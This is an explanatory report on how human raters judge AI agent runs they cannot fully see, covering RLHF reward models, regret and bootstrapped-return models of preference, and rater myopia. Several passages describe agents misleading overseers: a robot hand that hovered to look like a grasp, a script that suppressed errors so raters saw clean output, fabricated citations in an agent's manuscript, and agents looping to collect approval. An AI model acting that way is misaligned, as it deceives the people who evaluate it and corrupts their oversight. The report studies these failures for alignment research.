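# How human raters judge long AI agent runs when they cannot see the consequences

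## What is a rater shown, and what is missing?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools. It runs code, searches the web, edits files and sends messages, often over many steps and with nobody watching each one. In this report, a rater is anyone who judges the results, whether a paid annotator comparing one agent's work with another's, an expert grading a finished project, or an ordinary user pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Developers use the ratings to evaluate agents and to train them, commonly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a system learns to do what a model of human ratings scores highly.

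A rating can only reflect what the rater knew at the time, and raters often know only a small part of what happened during an agent's run. It is still unclear what ratings based on such partial knowledge measure, and what a system learns when developers train it on them.

### States, rewards and returns

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward. In the old video game Seaquest, for example, the player steers a submarine, shoots fish, picks up divers and must not run out of air. The state is the complete situation at one moment, including how much air remains. An action is what the player does next. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one run, and a clip is the part of a trajectory that a rater sees (research papers call this a "segment").

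A reward is a number that scores a single step, and the return is the total reward over the trajectory. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, write the return as

G = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where s₀, s₁ and so on are the successive states, R gives the reward for each, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the rewards that come later. At γ = 1 every reward counts in full.

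Two more quantities matter when someone cuts a trajectory into clips, and *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) defines both. The partial return is the total reward within the clip. The value of a state is the return an agent can expect from that state onward. Suppose a submarine earns one point for each fish it shoots. If it shoots three fish and ends the clip almost out of air, its partial return is 3, but its last state is worth perhaps 1. If it shoots two fish and ends the clip with a full tank of air, its partial return is 2, but its last state is worth perhaps 10.

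### From comparisons to behaviour

A game has a score. For most real tasks nobody can write the reward function down, so it has to come from somewhere else. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, inferred it from people's choices, using three processes that run side by side:

1. The agent acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more predicted reward.
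2. The system picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour and sends them to a rater, who chooses the better clip, declares a tie or answers "can't tell".
3. A neural network, the reward model, adjusts its predicted rewards until they fit the choices so far. Its new predictions go back to the agent.

This method is attractive because it needs little human feedback. Christiano and colleagues needed feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. OpenAI's post on the same work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. These took one person less than an hour, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of experience. But the reward model scores nearly all of the agent's behaviour, so a consistent mistake in the ratings also affects behaviour that no person looked at.

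To get from choices to rewards, the reward model needs an assumption about how people choose. The standard one makes the probability of preferring A to B a logistic function of the difference in their returns:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(G(A) − G(B)))

For clips, Christiano and colleagues replace G with the partial returns. The two submarine clips score 3 points and 2, a difference of 1. Since e^−1 is about 0.37 and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, the formula predicts that raters choose the three-fish clip 73% of the time. It predicts an even split when the returns are equal, and about 95% for the better clip when they differ by three points. Some versions multiply the difference by a constant that sets how strongly it affects raters' choices. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a rater answers at random one time in ten, because people make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious.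 This assumption lowers the 73% to 71% and caps every prediction at 95%.

Training uses the formula in reverse. If raters pick A over B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the reward model fits best when it scores A about one point above B. Training can recover only the differences between scores, because adding ten points to every trajectory would not change any choice. Lang and colleagues cite a proof by Skalse and colleagues that unlimited comparisons of this kind are still enough to determine the return of every possible trajectory up to an added constant, and therefore the best way to behave.

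The proof assumes that raters see the complete state throughout and compare whole trajectories, but the raters of 2017 compared clips instead. Their written instructions restricted them to what each clip showed: "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." Raters of the Atari games were also told to disregard how the agent had got into its situation, and to treat a clip that opened after the agent's death as average play. Under the rule about witnessed events, the three-fish submarine wins and its empty tank does not count. The next section covers whether people actually judge cut-off clips this way.

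### Hidden, unread, or still to come

Suppose a retailer asks an agent to move its order database to a new system overnight. At 6 a.m. the agent reports that it has moved all the records and that the tests pass. At 9 a.m. the operations manager opens the report, tries the new system for a few minutes and gives the job the highest rating. The migration has three faults, and she missed each for a different reason.

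One is a hidden state. A component failed to install during the night, and the agent's script discarded the error message, so nothing the manager can open shows the failure. Lang and colleagues start their analysis from a similar toy case, in which an agent installs graphics drivers and can suppress the errors. A rater who sees no error message cannot tell whether the agent left the system alone or botched the installation and hid the evidence. If raters give clean output the benefit of the doubt, training teaches the agent to hide errors (a later section gives the formal argument). Raters can lack information even when no script suppresses errors. Lang and colleagues point out that people who use ChatGPT with web access rate its answers without ever seeing the pages it read.

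Another fault is recorded in the log, but the manager misses it. The log has 30,000 lines, including a warning somewhere in the middle that the new system cut off several hundred delivery addresses. She is allowed to open the log, but she has a meeting at half past nine, so she reads only the top and bottom.

The last fault is that the new system stores times in a different time zone. This will cause no harm until the end of the month, when the billing program will put some orders on the wrong invoice. At nine in the morning, no wrong invoice exists yet, in the log or anywhere else.

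The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If the state is hidden, the manager needs access to it, through another camera angle or a script that records its errors. If the record is available but unread, she needs more time or help reading it. Neither remedy helps her judge the invoices, which requires waiting until the month ends, running a simulation, or making a forecast. In the vocabulary above, the failed component and the truncated addresses belong to the trajectory she is rating, while the invoices belong to the value of its last state.

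The line between what a rater is shown and what is missing isn't always clear. If nobody reads a warning, the rater knows no more than if it had been unreadable, and Lang and colleagues treat the growing time it takes to evaluate a run as another reason to expect that raters will have only a partial view. Some raters may also be able to predict a consequence that hasn't happened yet. A database specialist might have looked at the time zone setting and predicted the trouble with the invoices, even though the manager saw nothing unusual in it.

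The method assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the behaviour that leads to it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) states this assumption explicitly. It is plausible for a backflip, but the paper lists cases where it is less likely to hold, including highly technical or complex domains and actions with delayed effects, such as putting a new gene into an ecosystem. The paper's example of a long task is writing a fantasy novel, which a rater would have to read in full before giving a single score. It proposes using other AI systems to help with the evaluation, which would then depend partly on how good those systems are.

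### The robot hand, 2017

The best-known early case of raters going wrong for lack of information is still the clearest, because only one fact was missing. In the 2017 post, OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object while raters watched through a camera. A camera image is flat, so a hand hovering between the lens and the object can look the same as a hand that has closed around it. The robot ended up hovering its hand in front of the object instead of grasping it.

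A policy can "trick the evaluators", as OpenAI put it, without intending to. Early in training, the robot's hand moves more or less at random. Sometimes it passes in front of the object, and raters prefer those clips because they look like a grasp. The reward model learns to predict this preference, and the reinforcement learning algorithm then makes the movement more common. Hovering is presumably also easier to find by chance than a real grasp, so it gets reinforced sooner. OpenAI's post presents this as an illustration, with an animation but no count of how many raters were fooled, so it shows that the failure can happen but gives little evidence of how often.

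The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth. This worked because they knew which information was missing and could show it on the screen. Christiano and colleagues handled a similar problem differently in the robot tasks of the main experiment. The standard versions of those tasks penalise large torques, which a person watching a video cannot see, so the researchers removed the penalty from the reward. That is sensible for a benchmark, but the retailer cannot disregard its failed component in the same way.

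### From two-second clips to six-day runs

The clips in the 2017 experiments lasted one to two seconds, and raters took three to five seconds over the average comparison. In total, raters spent between 30 minutes and 5 hours on each experiment. Christiano and colleagues had looked for the shortest useful clip length. Below a certain length, raters spent their time working out what was going on, and above it, judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. The agent never got past the first level of the game Q*bert on human feedback, and the researchers suspected that short clips of that game were too confusing to judge.

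Most agent work in 2026 is also short. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, lasted about 45 seconds from when the agent started working to when it stopped. But the longest turns were growing quickly. Between the autumn of 2025 and January 2026, the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Experienced users let the agent proceed without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newcomers, though they also interrupted it more often.

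At the heavy end of use, watching stops being possible. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) puts independent operation at "minutes or hours", and by June 2026 the top 1% of the company's own users regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work in a day, spread over several agents at once. (These are running times. The "time horizons" that the evaluation organisation METR publishes are something else: as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, they measure how long a task would take a human expert, and agents usually finish faster.)

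Formal evaluations run even longer. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, write in *Transect* (2026) that an agent on a research task may work alone for days or weeks and hand parts of the job to hundreds of sub-agents, which are other agents it starts and instructs. One such run that they examined closely produced almost 13 million tokens (a token is a piece of text a little shorter than a word), 89% of them from sub-agents. Reading it all would take about 650 hours, or sixteen working weeks, assuming roughly three quarters of a word per token and roughly 250 words a minute.

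Even much shorter records can take too long to read in full. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions by searching, failed runs averaged 73 messages and 65,000 tokens, which would take a little over three hours to read at the same pace. The researchers judged reading each run from start to finish without guidance "prohibitively slow", so they had a language model mark the likely errors before four annotators divided up the cases. The annotators checked every mark against the record and could move, relabel or discard it, but the model's marks still determined where they looked first.

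Raters can also judge the final product without reading the record of the run. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and $3,000 of model usage to answer the central question of an unpublished research paper. The researchers who wrote that paper then graded the agent's manuscript as they would a conference submission. They had spent months on the same question, so they were about as well informed as raters get. Both manuscripts were confidently rejected. The grading took days, which is one reason the study covers only two papers.

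A manuscript is still the agent's own account of its run. Pilditch and colleagues warn that a finished paper can conceal fabricated data or invented citations. They examined a run from the same series of evaluations and looked up its references in three scholarly databases. They found no match for 18 of the 46 works the agent cited, compared with 4 of 69 in the human researchers' paper on the same question. An unmatched reference may still be real, so somebody has to check, and a reviewer who has only the manuscript cannot tell which 18 are unmatched.

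## When a clip stops early, what does the rater score?

The 2017 instructions told raters to judge only what they saw in a clip, and the training formula assumed that they did. But a rater who sees a submarine running low on air knows what is about to happen, and may find it hard to ignore that when comparing clips. If raters do count what they expect to happen next, an algorithm that assumes they don't will learn the wrong rewards.

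### Three scores for the same clip

Take a clip that starts in state s₀, ends in state s_T and collects rewards r₁, r₂ and so on up to r_T. Researchers have proposed three scores for it (all given here with later rewards counting in full):

partial return = r₁ + … + r_T

regret = V\*(s₀) − (r₁ + … + r_T + V\*(s_T))

bootstrapped return = r₁ + … + r_T + V(s_T)

V\*(s) is the value of a state if the agent acts as well as possible from there on. V(s) is the value the rater expects from that state, rightly or wrongly.

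Christiano and colleagues used partial return as the score. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed regret, which is the most reward the agent could have collected from the start of the clip, minus what it did collect and the most it can still collect. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, argued for bootstrapped return, which adds the rater's forecast of later rewards to the rewards in the clip. Each score goes into the same logistic formula for the probability that a rater chooses one clip over another, with the sign of regret reversed because less regret is better.

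Suppose two clips begin at the same point in a game. In clip A, the agent earns nothing and stops one step from a goal worth 10. In clip B, it earns 2 and stops where it can earn nothing more. The best possible result from the start is 10.

| Score | Clip A | Clip B | Chance that a rater prefers A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 2 | 12% |
| Regret | 10 − (0 + 10) = 0 | 10 − (2 + 0) = 8 | over 99% |
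| Bootstrapped return, if the rater expects the agent to reach the goal | 0 + 10 = 10 | 2 + 0 = 2 | over 99% |
| Bootstrapped return, if the rater expects it to reach the goal one time in ten | 0 + 1 = 1 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 27% |

Under partial return, A trails by two points and usually loses. Regret and bootstrapped return count the 10 points that the agent is about to collect, so A nearly always wins. The last row changes only the rater's opinion of the agent. If the rater expects the agent to reach the goal one time in ten, the end of clip A is worth 1 instead of 10, and most raters should choose B. Regret as Knox and colleagues define it cannot account for this doubt, because V\* assumes perfect play regardless of the agent's skill.

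### When the scores agree and when they don't

Regret and bootstrapped return gave the same answer in the example because both clips began in the same state, so the value of the start cancels out of the comparison. This agreement also requires that the rater expects perfect play and that chance plays no part. If two clips end in the same state, the value of the end cancels instead, and bootstrapped return reduces to partial return. If two clips start in the same state and both run to the end of the task, with no chance involved, all three scores agree because no reward remains after the clips end.

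Showing raters complete runs does not solve the problem, because a run can finish before "the end of the task", which here means a state after which nothing good or bad can happen. The retailer's agent finished its run at 6 a.m., but the wrong invoices were not due until the end of the month, so a rater who saw the whole run would still be scoring a clip.

Partial return, regret and bootstrapped return can favor different clips when the clips start from different states. For example, one submarine starts with little air and could shoot at most three more fish. It shoots one, and two are still within reach when the clip ends. Another starts with a full tank and could shoot ten, but it wastes time, shoots only one, and can reach only five more when the clip ends. Their partial returns are equal. With regret, the first submarine scores 0 and the second scores 4, so the formula predicts that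 98% of raters choose the first. With bootstrapped return, the first scores 3 and the second scores 6, so the formula predicts that 95% choose the second. Regret measures how well the agent played, while bootstrapped return combines what it collected during the clip with the position it reached. Christiano and colleagues could not reset their games to a chosen state, so their raters generally compared clips with different starting points, and the researchers acknowledged that this makes the choices harder to interpret.

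Partial return and regret also differ when luck affects the result. Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or toss a coin that gains 11 on heads and loses 10 on tails. The toss gains half a point on average, so it is the right decision. For cases like this, Knox and colleagues use a more general version of regret, which compares each action's expected result, before the coin lands, with the best expected result available. By that measure, clips of a winning toss and a losing toss are equally good, and both beat the safe option. By partial return, the winning toss scores highest, followed by the safe option and then the losing toss.

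If the prize drops to 9, the toss loses half a point on average and the agent should decline it. But a rater who always picks the higher partial return makes the same choices as before, so an algorithm cannot learn from any number of these choices whether to toss the coin. If raters sometimes make mistakes, as the logistic formula assumes, how often they do so depends on the prize, but the mistakes are so rare that they provide little information. Raters would prefer the safe option to a win about once in 8,000 comparisons when the prize is 9, and about once in 60,000 when it is 11.

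### Do people look past the end of the clip?

The 2017 robot-task results are weaker evidence than they appear that people choose between clips partly by what they expect to happen next, which is how Marklund and Van Roy interpret them. In those tasks, an agent trained on 1,400 comparisons did slightly better than an agent trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the reward model had learned to give credit to any behaviour that is usually followed by high rewards. But the comparisons came from a simulated rater, a program that picked the clip with the larger reward and made no prediction about what came after it, so the credit for likely later rewards must have arisen in the reward model.

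The car-racing game Enduro, from the same experiments, gives a better hint that raters look ahead. The score goes up when the agent passes other cars, which an untrained agent almost never manages by chance. Human raters tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, as one would expect if they were looking ahead, although the researchers only remarked on this tendency and did not measure it. The agent trained on the raters' judgments beat one trained on the real score with a comparable algorithm.

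Knox and colleagues tried to measure this in their 2022 paper. They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and taught them to steer a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid. The trip ended when the van reached its destination, which earned $50, or hit a sheep, which cost $50. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick, and some squares held a coin worth $1 or a roadblock that cost $1. After practising, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips and could also answer "same" or "can't tell". The researchers discarded data from people who did badly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

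They then tested how much probability each model gave to people's choices in comparisons held back from the fitting, using a loss where lower is better. Guessing 50% every time scores 0.69, while partial return scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57. This means partial return typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 54%, and regret about 57%. Answers of "same" hold both figures down, because neither model can do better than 50% on a tie. Regret fits better, but it still leaves much of what people chose unexplained.

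A simpler test in the same paper is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on the regret formula being exactly right. The researchers took pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return and checked whether the change in the van's prospects from the start of each clip to its end still affected people's choices. It did, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3, so these raters were scoring something beyond the money earned in the clip. But the test combines the value of the start with the value of the end, so it can't show whether people subtract the value of the start, which is where regret and bootstrapped return differ.

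The two models differed less in learned behaviour than in fit. When trained on about 180 comparisons or more, both produced near-optimal driving, with the regret model usually doing slightly better. With roughly 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons purely to improve the partial return model's results, and without that batch the partial return model did worse than a van moving at random.

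These raters were also unusually well prepared. They knew the price of everything on the map and had driven the van on it before rating. The researchers chose a task that is realistic in that bad moves are easy to spot but the best move is usually hard to work out. However, someone who reviews the log of an agent's database migration has rarely just done the same migration themselves.

### Reading regret as reward

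Most training methods still assume that raters judge by partial return. Knox and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a method learns if raters actually judge by regret.

If raters judge by regret, the step scores that best explain their choices are what reinforcement learning calls advantages. An action's advantage is the return expected after it minus the return expected after the best available action. The best action has an advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative one. In the example, the steps of clip A would add up to 0 and those of clip B to −8, although the true rewards were 0 and 2. Even the final step into the goal would get 0, since a competent agent would take it anyway.

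Training then treats these advantages as rewards. This does no harm as long as the best action in every state scores exactly 0. The most an agent can collect is then 0, and it can do so only by choosing a best action every time, which is also the best behaviour under the true rewards. The agent may even learn faster, because it finds out whether a step was good without having to reach the goal first. Knox and colleagues saw this speed-up across 100 small simulated tasks.

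Errors in the estimated scores cause problems because comparisons show only differences, so comparing clips of equal length can't determine the scores' overall level. Suppose the best actions are estimated at +0.1 instead of 0. A van that circles a block in four moves then gains 0.4 per lap, and can keep doing so forever without delivering anything. If the best actions are estimated at −0.1, every move lowers the van's total, so it scores higher by ending the episode, even in a task where it should keep going.

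Knox and colleagues tested this explanation in 1,080 training runs on 90 small grids, with simulated raters who judged by regret. In each run they compared an agent that treated the learned numbers as rewards with an agent that took the action with the highest advantage. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the sign of the best available loop predicted which agent would do better, and in the other two both agents were close to optimal. So the mistake was usually harmless in these grids, and when it did harm, the agent failed to stop at the right time.

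A partial remedy is to let some clips run past the end of the task, with the agent staying in its final state and receiving no reward. This gives the algorithm evidence that being finished is worth 0. In these experiments, it moved the scores of the best actions closer to 0, though not all the way.

The same analysis offers an explanation for a puzzling feature of chatbot training. Developers of systems such as ChatGPT trained a reward model on ratings of single replies, then trained the chatbot to maximise the score of each reply as if the conversation ended there. On the usual reading of those ratings, this ignores how a reply affects the rest of the conversation. Knox and colleagues point out that if raters judge by regret, each score already includes that expected effect, so choosing the best-scoring reply each time is correct without further planning. They are reinterpreting existing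 systems and did not measure what the raters had in mind. If this interpretation is right, the process relies entirely on the rater's foresight, and nothing later in training corrects a bad forecast.

### What the rater believes about the world

The operations manager and the database specialist both want correct invoices, but only the specialist expects trouble from the migration, so they would rate it differently. An algorithm given only their ratings might infer that the two people want different things.

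Bootstrapped return allows for this because it has separate terms for what the rater wants (the rewards) and what the rater expects (the value of the last state). Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under certain assumptions, enough comparisons recover the rewards correctly even if the rater's expectations are wrong. For example, if two clips end in the same state, the rater expects the same future after both, so the choice between them depends only on the rewards inside the clips. After training, the agent can discard the rater's forecasts, keep the rewards, and plan with its own knowledge of how the world works.

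Regret does not allow this separation. The rater in the earlier example thinks the agent will reach the goal one time in ten and gives clip A a 27% chance. An algorithm based on regret assumes the rater expects perfect play, so it can fit that low figure only by setting the goal's value at 1 point. Training on that value would teach even a perfectly capable agent to take the 2 points and end up in the dead end.

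Marklund and Van Roy demonstrated the separation on a grid of 25 squares with two simulated raters, who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner. One wrongly believed that the robot could leave through one wall and come back through the opposite one, and so thought highly of the other corners. The two raters made different choices, but the algorithm recovered the same goal from both. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, in a test that left out all pairs ending in the same square. That is eight times as many comparisons as 50 people made in the delivery study, for a much smaller map. Learning was slower when the raters' expectations carried more weight relative to the rewards, and faster when every clip ended in the same place.

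They also worked out what happens when the algorithm assumes one score and the rater uses another. The entries below show whether unlimited comparisons lead to rewards that match the rater's goals, for an agent that knows how its environment works.

| The rater judges by | Algorithm assumes partial return | Algorithm assumes regret | Algorithm assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | yes | not in general | yes |
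| Regret | only if the rater's beliefs are correct | only if the rater's beliefs are correct | only if the rater's beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | not in general | not in general | yes |

Assuming bootstrapped return is the safest choice in this table. It covers partial return as a special case, because a rater who ignores the future is one whose V is 0 everywhere. But the proof assumes that in the future the rater imagines, the effects of any clip eventually fade. That is reasonable for a robot moving around a grid, but much less so for an agent that can delete the only copy of a database. The method also leaves the forecasting to the agent, so it helps only if the agent's model of the world is better than the rater's.

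### What the rater believes about the agent

A rater who understands the environment perfectly can still misjudge how well the agent will act in it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a car that can take a short road along the edge of a cliff or a long road away from it. A clip shows the car driving the cliff road without a mistake. That route is better for a flawless driver, so a rater who judges by regret should prefer it. But if the trained car copies the route imperfectly, or drives badly past the point where the clip stopped, that preference leads it off the cliff.

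In Dandekar and colleagues' model, which keeps the form of regret, the rater compares an action with what this agent would do rather than with perfect play. The ideal belief, in their account, describes the best agent that training on these comparisons could produce. That agent may be much better than the one in the clip and still fall well short of perfect. Nobody knows what it will be like before training it, and they accept that holding the ideal belief might take an oracle.

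They also prove a limit on the damage. If the rater's estimate of one action's value is wrong by δ, the trained agent loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in expected return, where γ is the factor that shrinks later rewards. An error of one point can therefore reduce the return by at most 10 points at γ = 0.9 and 100 points at γ = 0.99, so the guarantee weakens as later rewards count for more. It covers only a simple case, with one-step clips, raters who never slip, and an agent that follows every preference.

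To test a less tidy case, they simulated an agent that moved at random some fraction of the time, on a grid with a goal worth +200 and two cliffs worth −200 each. They varied both the true fraction and the fraction the simulated rater believed. The correct belief gave the best result in three of the four settings. In the fourth, the agent moved at random 10% of the time, and raters who believed it never did so trained it to an average return of 3.1, compared with 1.5 for raters with the correct belief.

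In this grid, underrating a capable agent lowered the average return more than overrating a clumsy one, which doesn't quite fit the lesson of the cliff road. When the agent moved at random half the time, assuming it was flawless lowered the return from −7.4 to −8.5. When the agent was flawless, assuming it moved at random half the time lowered the return from 7.9 to 3.5.

Dandekar and colleagues ran the human study to test whether people's beliefs about an agent influence their choices at all. They recruited 259 people online and told them that their preferences would help improve a self-driving car. One group first watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of simulated driving clips. All the driving was legal, but in each pair one car drove cautiously and the other drove faster, in a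 way that would be dangerous if executed imperfectly.

People who had seen the crash leaned more towards the cautious clips than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In random pairs with one person from each group, the person who saw the crash leaned further towards caution 31 percentage points more often than the person who saw the good driving. People who saw no video did not differ significantly from either group.

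This result is tentative. After attention checks and balancing, the analysis covered 46 people per group, little more than half of those recruited, and it used only the answers in which people said they were extremely confident. A crash video might also make people more careful about driving in general, whatever they think of this car. A language model scored participants' written comments and found lower ratings of the car in the crash group, which suggests that the videos did change their opinion of it, though their mood may have changed as well. The study supports the claim that what raters have recently seen an agent do can shift their ratings of other clips, but it doesn't show that they work out the consequences of the agent's weaknesses in the way the model describes.

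### What current methods assume, and how long a clip should be

This research has changed common practice only a little. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (August 2026) note in *SP3O* that most of the literature still assumes partial return. Their own method trains an agent directly on comparisons of clips, without a reward model. It assumes that raters add to what they see a forecast of how the agent would do if it kept behaving as it does now. Assmus and colleagues argue that this is easier for raters than judging regret, because people can extrapolate from the behaviour they are watching but may not know what perfect behaviour would be. In the example, their rater would value the end of clip A at 1 if this agent usually misses the goal, while a rater who follows Dandekar and colleagues' ideal would value it more highly if training is likely to fix the problem.

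If raters have to forecast, clip length determines how much they can see and how much they must forecast. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame. In the robot tasks, using single frames would have required far more comparisons to reach the same results. In the Atari games, longer clips were often easier to compare because they gave more context. The researchers chose their clip length to make good use of raters' time, and did not test how well people judge what comes next.

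Assmus and colleagues turn the trade-off into a formula. If a rater can watch N steps in total, cut into clips of L steps, then with probability 1 − δ (here δ is a small chance of failure) the error in estimating how good the agent is stays below

(1/(1 − γ)) × √(L × log(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) × ν

The first part grows with L, because the same viewing time covers fewer clips. The second part contains ν, the largest error in the rater's forecast, and shrinks slowly as clips get longer, because the forecast then concerns more distant rewards, which count for less. With γ = 0.99, a forecast that is wrong by 10 points adds 9.6 to the limit for a clip of 5 steps and 6.1 for a clip of 50. The formula does not assume that raters forecast better after watching for longer, although real raters might well do so.

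In a simulated running task, the best clip length rose with the amount the rater could watch, as the formula predicts. But the raters in these robot experiments were programs. The researchers set each program's forecast to the reward the run actually went on to collect, which a person who sees only the clip has to guess.

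## Are raters short-sighted?

Raters who have to forecast where a clip leads may forecast badly, or they may forecast well but give later consequences less weight than their own goals warrant. The second error is rater myopia. The retailer's operations manager cares about next month's invoices as much as this morning's tests. If she had known that the invoices were at risk and still given the top rating because the tests passed, her rating would have been myopic. She didn't know, so her error was in forecasting.

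People often confuse rater myopia with a claim about the learning system. Some researchers argue that an agent trained on human feedback should pursue the best immediate rating and ignore later ones, because the rater has already taken the consequences into account. Both ideas give the present more weight than the future, but the argument about agents depends on raters not being short-sighted.

### Leaving the foresight to the rater

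Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built a training method on this argument called TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"). (Knox later led the studies of regret in the previous section.) A person watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval as it acts. Because people take a moment to react, TAMER credits each signal to the agent's last few actions. It fits a model that predicts the feedback for any action in any state, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback.

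In the usual notation, the value of an action is

Q(s, a) = H(s, a) + γ × (the value of the best action in the next state)

where H is the predicted human feedback. TAMER sets γ, the discount factor, to zero, so the second term disappears and the agent maximises H alone.

Learning from a trainer's verdicts is meant to ease a hard problem in ordinary reinforcement learning, known as credit assignment. When a reward arrives at the end of a game, the algorithm must work out which of the many earlier moves led to it. Knox and Stone argued that an attentive trainer does most of this work, because the trainer can consider an action's long-term effects and respond within seconds. The algorithm then only has to learn to predict the trainer's verdicts.

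This can make learning very fast. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a TAMER agent on a version of the video game Super Mario, with one of the researchers as trainer. It scored 120 points after 12 attempts, while a standard reinforcement learning algorithm took about 500 attempts to reach that score. But a more elaborate algorithm without a human trainer scored about 149, close to the best possible, after 300 attempts, and the TAMER agent never played that well.

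Leike and colleagues give a reason to expect such a ceiling. A person has to know roughly what the best behaviour is to judge single actions by their long-term value, so an agent that follows those judgements will seldom do much better than the person could. They prefer to have people judge outcomes and let the agent work out which actions led to them. They cite a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, that no human would have recommended but that turned the game in its favour. A trainer who rated the program move by move would presumably have marked it down.

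### Generous raters and agents that circle

If people's feedback were an ordinary reward, an agent should do better by considering the total feedback it expects in future. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found that this can stop the agent from ever finishing its task, because people tend to give more positive feedback than negative. They looked back at 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill, and found that 45 had given more positive feedback than negative, while the other had given equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game, but their trainers had still given them more praise than criticism.

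Suppose a trainer's feedback averages +0.5 points per step, and the agent is ten steps from the goal. Reaching the goal earns an extra 10 points and ends the episode. Going straight there earns 15 points, while walking in a circle earns 0.5 points per step for as long as the agent continues. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, later points shrink so quickly that finishing is worth 7.1 and circling only 5. At γ = 0.99, finishing is worth 13.9 and circling 50. At γ = 1, the value of circling grows without limit, so no fixed bonus for finishing can match it.

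The delivery van in the previous section could also end up circling, but only because of errors in the estimated scores. Here it can happen even with perfect estimates, because the trainer gives positive feedback to mean "good, keep going", while the algorithm treats it as reward to accumulate.

Knox and Stone tested this on a small maze in which a simulated robot had to find water at least 19 moves away. They recruited trainers online and gave each an agent with one of five discount factors (γ) from 0 to 1. Across 42 trainers, agents reached the goal steadily less often as γ rose, and the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was large (p = 0.0006). For 35 of the 42 trainers, the learned rewards contained at least one loop with a positive total, so an agent with γ = 1 that maximised them would never have finished. Even among trainers who gave mostly negative feedback, half created such a loop.

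They also tested different discount factors (γ) on the feedback models of the 19 people who had trained the hill-climbing car. At γ = 1, all 19 models produced the worst possible performance, and at γ = 0.99, 18 did. The cars that failed collected more predicted approval than the cars that reached the top. However, these people had been training agents with γ = 0, and they might have given different feedback to an agent with another γ. In the maze, most trainers whose agents had a γ of 0.99 or 1 gave more negative feedback than positive.

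Knox and Stone then stopped ending the episode at the goal. They sent the robot back to the start and kept adding to its total, so it could still earn approval after finishing. With 107 trainers, agents with discount factors (γ) from 0 to 0.99 now did about equally well. Agents with γ = 0.99 had also learned more about where the goal was. When the researchers blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 successfully trained agents with γ = 0.99 found another way, compared with 1 of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values.

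These experiments support setting γ to zero when a task has a definite end, but not for the original reason. They show that adding up generous feedback goes wrong, which could be true whether or not trainers think ahead. An agent that collects a little approval for every progress update on a database migration might similarly learn to produce more updates. Changing the task also has limits. The maze was small enough for the algorithm to recalculate the value of every square many times a second. In larger tasks, an algorithm must focus on the states near the agent. When Knox and Stone imposed this restriction, the typical agent needed 250 steps to find the goal for the first time instead of 70.

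### The same step, a different rating

Adding up feedback also assumes that a given action earns roughly the same feedback each time. In 2009 Knox and Stone suspected that the feedback changes, because trainers would expect more as the agent improved, but they had not tested this.

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people to teach a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. The researchers told each person that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this. In its first two runs, a bad dog walked straight across the green squares, an alright dog took a needlessly long detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third run, every dog took the detour. After each step, people rated the dog on a slider from −50 (harshest punishment) to +50 (greatest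 reward).

The first step of the third run was the same for everyone, but ratings of it varied with the dog people had watched before. The average rating was +9.8 after a bad dog, −18.3 after an alright dog and −10.8 after a good one. The average after a bad dog differed clearly from the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other.

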